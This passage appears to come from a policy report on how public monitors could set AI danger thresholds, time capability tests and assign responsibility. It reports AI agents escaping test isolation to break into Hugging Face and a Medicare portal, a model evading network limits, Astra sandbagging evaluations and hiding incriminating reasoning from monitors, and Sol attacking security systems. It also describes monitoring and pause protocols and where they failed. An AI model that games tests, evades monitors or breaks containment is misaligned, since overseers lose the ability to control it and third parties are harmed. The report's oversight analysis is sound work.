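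The inquiry gave Australia a forum where it could demand this account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and Kwon came instead. Kwon could apologise for the company and describe its new policy, but his title suggests that he ran neither the evaluation nor the response. Legislators in similar inquiries could ask to hear from the person responsible for the control that failed, as well as a senior representative.

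The rules described above probably would not have forced an earlier warning. California's law defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, none of which the Medicare breach seems to have involved. The EU Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows that its model was involved. Counting from 12 August, the deadline would have been 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email, but a breach this minor might not count as serious. Reports under both sets of rules also go to officials in California and Brussels, not to the website's owner.

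The White House accord fits the incident better in one respect, because it specifically directs companies to stop their models from hacking. But all reports under it go to the company's own board. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. Such a rule would need a named recipient as well as a deadline, since OpenAI's email was late and then went unread for a day and a half.

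## Setting and watching thresholds of danger

The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 did little damage. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to attack well-protected systems with nobody guiding it. Wallach's second task was to warn of changes like this before they happen. To give such warnings, a monitor needs thresholds of danger, which are levels of capability, scale or harm set in advance at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop.

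### The parts of a threshold

A working threshold has six parts. The table illustrates them with the cyberattack threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. Under this policy, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

| Part | Question it answers | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold |
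|---|---|---|
| Danger level | What is too dangerous without stronger safeguards? | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal |
| Indicator | What do testers measure in its place? | Scores on hacking benchmarks, and experts' trials |
| Warning level | Which result calls for preparation? | The High level, or any result that cannot rule out Critical |
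| Schedule | When do testers measure? | During development and before release |
| Declaration | Who decides that a model has crossed? | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, but OpenAI's leaders can override it |
| Action | What must follow? | Safeguards during development as well as before release |

The indicator is only a substitute for the danger. Nobody can let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it could shut the grid down, so testers ask it to exploit known software flaws or attack copies of real systems. A model may do well on these tests and fail in the real world, or the reverse.

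People must declare that a threshold has been crossed and act on it, and a monitor can check these responsibilities like any others. The monitor should ask who can declare a crossing, what that person loses by declaring one, and whether the response is already in writing. If executives choose the response only after seeing the result, they can choose one that suits the release date.

### How early the warning must come

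Suppose that a measured capability doubles every four months and testers measure it every six. Between tests it can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. A model that scores 35 per cent of the danger level at one test could therefore reach the danger level by the next. If the warning level were any higher than 35 per cent, a model could pass one test without a warning and be over the danger level at the next. In general:

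warning level = danger level × 2^(−t/d)

Here t is the time between tests and d is the doubling time. Four months is a little shorter than one published estimate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated that the length of cyber task AI models can complete with 80 per cent reliability doubles every 4.7 months.

The next table gives the highest safe warning level, as a percentage of the danger level, for several doubling times and schedules.

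| Doubling time | Tests every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 71% | 89% |
| 4 months | 35% | 59% | 84% |
| 3 months | 25% | 50% | 79% |
| 2 months | 12.5% | 35% | 71% |

The calculation rests on assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that the measure of capability can meaningfully double. Task length can, but a model that scores 60 per cent on a benchmark can't double its score. It also assumes that capability grows smoothly, whereas developers release new models at intervals, and a single release could bring more than one doubling. Testing every new model, as well as testing on a schedule, reduces this second problem.

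The calculation also assumes that tests find everything a model can do and that the developer responds immediately. If tests might reveal only half of a model's capability, the warning level has to be halved, from 35 to about 18 per cent. If the developer needs a month to interpret the results and put safeguards in place, capability can grow for seven months instead of six, and the warning level has to fall from 35 to 30 per cent.

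Faster growth is the most serious problem, because the old warning level then leaves less time before a model reaches the danger level. If the doubling time drops to three months right after a model scores just under 35 per cent of the danger level, the model passes that level after four and a half months and is 41 per cent over it by the next test. With a doubling time of two months, it passes the danger level after three months and reaches 2.8 times that level by the next test.

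Some evidence suggests a speed-up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. If a doubling time of four months shrank to two, the warning level for six-monthly tests would fall from 35 to 12.5 per cent.

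A monitor could set the warning level for the fastest growth it considers plausible, but the alarm may then sound earlier than necessary. A warning level of 12.5 per cent is three doublings below the danger level, so if the doubling time turns out to be four months after all, the alarm will sound a year before the danger level is reached. The action at the warning level should therefore be fairly modest, such as monthly tests and work on safeguards. A halt can wait until the danger level, provided the more frequent tests begin on time.

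### What compute, capability and harm each miss

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds by training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers plan their compute before training begins, so a monitor can be warned before the model exists. Compute also doesn't depend on test results, which a model could distort by underperforming.

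But training compute doesn't measure what a model can do. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below California's threshold but still above Europe's. Neither figure accounts for the extra computing a model may do when it reasons at length about a question, or for the tools a customer connects to it.

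The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has proposed federal rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it wants annual reviews and an eventual move to capability thresholds. The financial tests exempt small firms, but they would also exempt one that built something dangerous cheaply.

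Capability thresholds measure danger more directly, but they depend on honest and competent tests. Some models can now undermine those tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. Researchers had pushed the model to evade monitoring in these trials, so the finding does not show that Astra does this unprompted. Even so, a low score is now weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Capability tests also usually examine one model at a time, and may miss what many systems can do together.

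Recorded harm is the hardest of the three to dispute, but it is also the last to appear. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A monitor that waited for harm on that scale would be too late to warn of it and could only investigate.

Near misses come earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that one well-known break-in was among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A monitor could set a quarterly threshold for such incidents. However, a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a simple count would penalise diligence. The monitor would also need to know how thoroughly each company had searched.

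The three kinds of threshold work best for different purposes. A monitor can use compute to choose which developers to examine, and capability tests to determine which safeguards they need. Records of harm and near misses can then show whether the other two thresholds were set at the right level.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this first conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

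Acting on a still uncertain result was right, because confirmation took another 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the model had a perfect score on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found two unknown flaws while taking it. In trials run by experts, it turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks. OpenAI then declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

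OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get these first, followed by people doing defensive work through the Daybreak Blue programme. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

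OpenAI issued both statements in the company's name, and neither identifies the person who made the decision. The company had written its own definition of danger before it tested Astra. Within a month of the first warning, it ran further tests, declared that the threshold had been crossed, and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release.

To its credit, OpenAI announced a result that delayed its own product. But an outsider cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group unanimously supported the release or the chief executive overruled the group. A monitor should ask for a short signed record of each decision that includes the recommendation, any dissent, the decision-maker's name and the evidence they had seen.

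OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and Astra reached Critical about seven months later. A company that tested every six months would have run just one test in between.

### Anthropic's thresholds and the pledge to pause

In early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned a model's ability to automate AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but qualified its confidence in that conclusion.

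Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition is reasonable in that a pause by the more careful company may not prevent the danger if a rival with weaker safeguards is about to build an equally dangerous model. But the same test result can now lead to a halt in one month and not the next, depending on what a competitor has just released. A monitor would have to assess Anthropic's lead over its competitors as well as its models, and Anthropic would have an interest in the result.

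Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. In its first risk report, Anthropic assessed both what its systems could do and how well its precautions worked. This is better than reporting capability scores alone, since a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one with none. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is designed above all for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a threshold turns out to be misplaced, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken its word.

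In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But the company judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true because CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model could help a capable group without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. Monitors who record only whether a model crossed a threshold would miss that help, so they should also record how close each model came.

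The next month, Anthropic assessed another model, Claude Opus 5, partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5. Comparisons like this avoid repeating expensive tests, but any error in the first assessment carries over to the second. A model that is weaker overall can also still be better at one dangerous task.

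Anthropic has since slowed down, though no threshold required it to. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on safety and security. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he described such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The delay is evidence of caution, but it can't replace the old pledge, because nobody outside the company can rely on it to delay voluntarily again.

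### When the tests run out

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Around the same time, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

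To estimate a model's time horizon, testers must find the task length at which it starts to fail about half the time. They therefore need a test set with enough tasks that are too long for the model to complete reliably. If the model completes nearly everything in the set, the testers know that its horizon is long but not how long. Suppose a model's true horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months. Six months later it will be about 45 hours, but testers using the same tasks may still be able to conclude only that it is at least 16.

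A result like this is still useful if the warning level is low enough. With six-monthly tests and a four-month doubling time, a danger level of 40 hours needs a warning level of about 14, so the monitor should act on a result of "at least 16 hours". If the danger level is 100 hours, the warning level is about 35, and nobody can tell from the tests whether the model has reached it. The monitor should then act as if it has, as OpenAI did in August, until somebody can show otherwise.

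Meanwhile, the monitor can look for better ways to measure danger. Harder tests are the obvious choice, and OpenAI's second set of software flaws shows that a company can sometimes build them quickly. But tasks that take people weeks are slow and expensive to produce, since someone has to time people doing them. Experts can probe a model directly, as they did with Astra, although different experts may get different results. The monitor can also measure effects on real work. METR's finding about the pace of improvement at Anthropic is an example.

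On 30 November OpenAI suggested another indicator, perplexity. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that they would set successive thresholds using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. For example, a model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight.

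Perplexity remains useful for longer than a benchmark on which models already score 100 per cent. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. Perplexity may be a fair way for one company to follow its own progress, but a regulator could not yet use it to hold two companies to the same limit.

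OpenAI's proposed test for crossing the first threshold is more promising: whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Monitoring matters whichever danger a model poses, and OpenAI's own results suggest that it is becoming harder. The company found Astra harder to monitor than Sol because Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because its tests showed that Astra broke safety restrictions less often. A firm threshold for monitorability would have to specify whether better behaviour can make up for a model being harder to monitor.

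### The break-in during a test

Developers have traditionally done their most thorough checks just before release, which can be too late. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. No customer had access to the agents, and they attacked without being told to by a malicious user.

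OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied equivalent protection to the agents in the test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of advanced models and on the largest training runs, which it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.

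OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what kind of incident the system had to catch.

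Someone also has to act on an alert. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that a new control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The whole sequence would have taken about an hour in July. But each of the three teams might wait for another to give the order, so one duty officer should have the authority to stop a run alone.

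A second incident tested part of this arrangement on 20 September, when a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The isolation had failed again, but this time OpenAI noticed during the run. OpenAI estimated in August that such monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

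### Checks before training and internal use

OpenAI now reviews safety at three stages, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model starts in isolated research, moves to practical use by employees and finally goes to the public, and it needs a safety review before each move. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

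A check before training is the hardest to design because there is no model to test yet. Reviewers can examine the planned compute, the previous model's results, the isolation of the training environment and who can stop the run. Once training starts, testers can examine unfinished versions of the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

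The check before internal use can be much stricter because there is a model to test. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, and OpenAI then restricted access for an initial period. One of its tests, based on the July incident, gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

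*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law to replace these voluntary checks. The largest developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training a new advanced model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. A qualified agency could set capability thresholds that a developer could not pass without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei suggests no values for them.

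The main objection is that a company that stops for a review loses time to rivals. OpenAI has complained that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is a good argument for common rules but a weak one for skipping the check, since Hugging Face had no say in the risk that OpenAI took in July.

Amodei also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, with an exception for safety work. This would give testers time to finish before the new model speeds up work on the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which it may lengthen. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about Astra, so a 14-day wait would have ended before the most important question was answered. A safer rule would set a minimum number of days and also require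 that the tests be complete, as judged by a named person outside the research team.

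## Public bodies proposed to do the monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a danger threshold. Lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists have proposed several public bodies that could take over some of this work. The proposals differ in what the body would see, whether it could block a deployment, who would appoint and fund it, and what it would do about responsibility.

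### Coordinating committees

Marchant and Wallach turned their 2013 idea of a coordinating committee into a fuller design two years later. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Coordinating Technology Governance*, they proposed one committee for each emerging technology, with a pilot in a young field such as AI or synthetic biology. They compared it to an orchestra's conductor, because it would coordinate the agencies, companies and campaigners already working on a technology without taking over their jobs. It would:

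- collect research, rules and voluntary programmes in one public place
- look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions among the rules
- report when a technology is about to cross a critical threshold
- bring the parties together to negotiate solutions

The list includes Wallach's second task, the threshold reports, but not his first. The committee might notice that no rule requires a responsible person for some kind of system, but it would not ask who is responsible. Looking for such gaps is still useful, since a committee for self-driving cars could have pointed out that British authorisation does not cover tests with a safety driver, the kind of test in which Elaine Herzberg died.

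The committee would have to try soft law first, meaning standards, codes and commitments that governments do not enforce directly. It would propose legislation only if soft law was impossible or insufficient. Marchant and Wallach considered legislation too slow for these technologies. They also thought the committee could gain bargaining power by warning an industry that any law it recommended would probably be more bureaucratic than a code the industry wrote for itself.

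The obvious weakness of soft law is that companies can ignore it. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, suggested that others could enforce it indirectly:

- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it counts breaking a public promise as one. It could therefore pursue a company that signed a code and ignored it.
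- Courts can use an accepted standard to judge whether a company took due care.
- Insurers can make a standard a condition of cover. Insurers of nanotechnology firms increasingly require a risk management programme.
- Large customers, research funders and journals can refuse to buy, fund or publish work that does not meet the standard.

These methods could enforce responsibility as well as safety. An insurer could refuse to cover an AI agent until the company had named someone who could stop it and shown that the person could do so at night. But the FTC's method holds companies only to what they have promised, which gives them a reason to promise less. Even if the FTC could have enforced Anthropic's old pledge to pause development, it cannot do so now that Anthropic has withdrawn it.

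In 2015 Marchant and Wallach left open who would appoint the committee's members, and they called funding probably the most problematic question. The closest precedent, the International Council on Nanotechnology, is no longer active. Its industry members paid $50,000 a year, and some campaign groups were reluctant to join a body that industry financed. Marchant and Wallach preferred other models, such as the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund jointly.

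A pilot project that began in spring 2016 planned an international committee alongside several national or regional ones, because no country can settle a question like autonomous weapons alone. The project does not appear to have produced a working committee. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) still listed the committees among proposals for governing AI.

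Even a working committee would have generated no data of its own and could not have demanded any from a company, so it would have learned about the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal only when OpenAI chose to tell someone. Marchant and Wallach accept that the committee can succeed only if the parties think cooperation is in their interest. A monitor is most needed when a developer has found something embarrassing in its own records, but that developer may well think cooperation is not in its interest.

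### A commission, an agency and a safety board

Three American proposals would create a permanent public body with more expertise or more power. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014. He was mainly concerned that existing agencies encounter robots one case at a time and lack the engineers to understand them. For example, when drivers reported that Toyota cars were accelerating by themselves, transport officials had to ask NASA to help examine the software. Calo's commission would advise agencies, legislators and courts, but would not write rules at first.

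In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a much stronger body, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm, and could require companies to disclose how their algorithms work. It could also keep the most dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. Tutt thought courts would struggle to deal with harm from algorithms after it occurred, partly because it would be hard to decide who was responsible.

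Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who later worked with Falco on the proposal for independent audits, suggested a national algorithms safety board in 2016. It would review plans for important systems before they were built, monitor the systems continuously in use, and study serious failures. He modeled the study of failures on the work of the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash.

These bodies would have handled the invented benefits agency differently. The commission might have advised the city to write better contracts. Tutt's agency would have required the integrator to test the agent on sample claims. The agent might have passed, because its recommendations could be accurate even though nobody at the city could stop it on a Friday evening. A trial of the product would probably miss that fault, which was in how the city deployed the agent. Shneiderman's planning review would have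 come early enough to add the missing details to the log, and his monitors might have noticed that the agent was closing 40 claims a day without a caseworker.

The table compares the four designs. The last column is a judgement about what each would do for a monitor of responsibility.

| Body | What it would see | Could it block a deployment? | Who would appoint and fund it | What it would do about responsibility |
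|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating committee | Public material and what members volunteer | No | Undecided | Find gaps in the rules |
| Robotics commission | Problems that other public bodies bring to it | No | The federal government | Advise whoever has to decide |
| Drug-style agency | Trial results and required disclosures | Yes | The federal government | Make the company prove that its product is safe |
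| Safety board | Plans, systems in use and evidence from failures | Only if its planning review could refuse consent | A national public body, with details to settle | Establish what went wrong and who was involved |

None of the proposed bodies would routinely check that a named person at the deployer knows the role and can act. Tutt's agency could add this check most easily, because it could refuse approval until the applicant identified such a person for every deployment of a certain kind. The agency would also need rules for renewing approval, because an AI model, unlike a drug, may change every few weeks after its trials.

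A body that investigates failures should be separate from the one that grants approvals, because officials who approved a system have a reason to defend that decision. The NTSB was free to criticise Arizona's transport department over the Tempe crash, while the department might not have criticised itself. But an investigator that can only make recommendations relies on a regulator to act on them.

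### When no single group is responsible

All four designs mostly examine one system or one company at a time. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, argue that this is not enough, because automated systems can cause widespread harm even when no single company, army or other unified group is mainly accountable for creating them, a problem they call "diffusion of responsibility". A well-known real case is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

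One of the paper's fictional stories shows how such harm could be slower and harder to notice. Scientists release a program that predicts from public information whether a person is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them turn to theft. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests reaches social media and enters the program's data as confirmation that its predictions were right.

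Checking each employer separately might not reveal this. Suppose 100,000 good candidates each apply to five employers, and each employer's program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the programs make unrelated mistakes, a candidate's chance of five rejections is 0.1⁵, so about one person is rejected by all five. If all five employers use the same program, it rejects the same 10,000 people every time. An auditor who checked only one employer would find a 10 per cent error rate in either case.

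The Santander simulation raised a similar problem within one bank, where a senior manager can at least be held responsible for the combined result. There is no such manager across many companies. Each employer in the example could have a capable, well-informed person responsible for its hiring program, and all of them would then pass Wallach's first check.

In Critch and Russell's more extreme story, companies automate their management because it is cheaper and faster. The automated companies then prefer to trade with one another, since people slow them down. Eventually a group of mining, building, transport and manufacturing companies supplies all its own needs and no longer has a commercial reason to protect people. The change is gradual, and people cannot agree when to stop it. The story is an illustration and gives no evidence of how likely this is.

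Critch and Russell propose that one or more institutions watch how computing and communications systems interact around the world. The institutions would look for harmful patterns that no company was responsible for preventing, and would assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the systems. They would need at least three kinds of information:

- what each important algorithm does and how people work with it, recorded in a standard form like the diagrams software engineers use
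- how much computing and communications capacity each company uses, in reports that auditors can check
- who is training or distributing the largest models and computing clusters

For the last of these, the paper cites figures that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, gave the US Senate in 2023. His examples were clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

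This information would probably not have exposed the problem with the hiring program, because the program might need very little computing power. Records of communications could provide a useful clue by showing that five employers were all consulting the same program. The overseer would also need to follow the same applicants from one employer to the next, and then on to the police, to find out whether the program was shutting people out. A database that tracked people this way would threaten their privacy. A worldwide record of who runs which systems would also threaten company secrets, because it would be very attractive to spies and competitors. Critch and Russell leave open whether the public, governments, an international charity or a professional body should see the record.

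A narrower version looks more achievable. A stock exchange can see every trade in its own market, and a circuit breaker can halt trading before anyone decides which firm is to blame. Financial regulators could similarly track how many lenders rely on the same model and what share of applicants all of them refuse. A company that had been warned about a harmful pattern would also find it harder to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

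### One international body or several

Harm that crosses borders is an argument for international oversight, but not necessarily for a single organisation. Cihon and colleagues studied the history of trade, climate and other agreements to see when centralisation helps.

A central body's main advantage is power. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental agreements are split among many bodies, which can work against each other. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a substitute for more harmful chemicals, although they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree on a correction. A central body is also cheaper to take part in, because poorer countries and charities cannot send people to every meeting. Several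 small bodies would also have to compete for the same few AI experts.

The first argument against centralisation is that international agreement can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a large cut in tariffs, while a later round of talks with 125 parties took 91 months. A capability that doubled every four months would double 22 times in 91 months, so an agency that took that long to set up might begin work with badly outdated thresholds. A central body can also give companies that want to influence the rules a single place to lobby, and if it fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in later and better proposals.

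Negotiators must also choose between wide membership and strict rules. According to Cihon and colleagues, the Paris climate agreement was weakened so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval. The states that lead in AI are powerful and may be among those most opposed to global regulation. Cihon and colleagues suggest that these states might accept at least some rules through separate treaties on narrower subjects, such as testing standards or liability for autonomous weapons.

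The study concludes that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design may be worse than having no central body. It predicts that governance will remain fragmented for the time being and recommends monitoring whether the separate efforts are coordinating themselves.

Renewed calls in 2026 for a United Nations agency on AI raise the same choices. The weapons talks in Geneva show the drawbacks of wide membership. An agency open to every country could probably collect incident reports and spread good practice, much as Wallach and Marchant's international committee would have, but it is much harder to imagine it inspecting an American or Chinese laboratory. A small agreement among the countries where the largest developers train their models could go further, but other countries would bear some of the risk without having a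 say. Either arrangement would do the most for responsibility by settling which government must answer, and through which office, when a developer's system causes harm abroad, since Australia had no such office to call in the summer of 2026.

### Plans for federal review in the United States

The American plan for reviewing new models weakened as it developed. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, cites a 4 May New York Times report that the White House was considering a working group that could oversee tests before deployment. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft order that month gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that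 President Trump withdrew an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive.

The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows up to 30 days. It directs officials to set up a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

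This is a modest improvement for Wallach's second task. A public official whose identity is known decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, whereas OpenAI announced its decisions on Astra in the company's name. But the order requires no safeguards or delay if a model is over the threshold. It covers only cyberattacks, so a model could be dangerous in other ways without crossing the threshold. It also applies shortly before release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing.

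Critics of longer reviews make a serious argument that each week of review delays repairs, because defenders use new models to find and fix flaws in their own software, and that a rival abroad may not wait. This is a good reason to give hospitals and banks early access to a model, as the order does through its trusted partners, but a weaker reason for a 14-day limit. That limit would have been too short even for OpenAI's own tests of Astra.

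Reviews may also favour large companies. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials completed the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that does not justify hiding the procedure, which small companies need to read in order to follow.

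The government has blocked models without using this scheme. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users had got past the models' safeguards. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks. The department used a power that the voluntary scheme lacks, but it did so after the models were released. A developer planning its next model would want to know in advance what could lead to such an order.

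The U.S. government has few testers of its own. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people thought this could bring the centre more money and attention, while others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. Publishing the findings would help to address that fear, because outsiders could compare them with what the government did in response.

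*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The force is commissioning a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", among other subjects. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches and other incidents. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to take responsibility.

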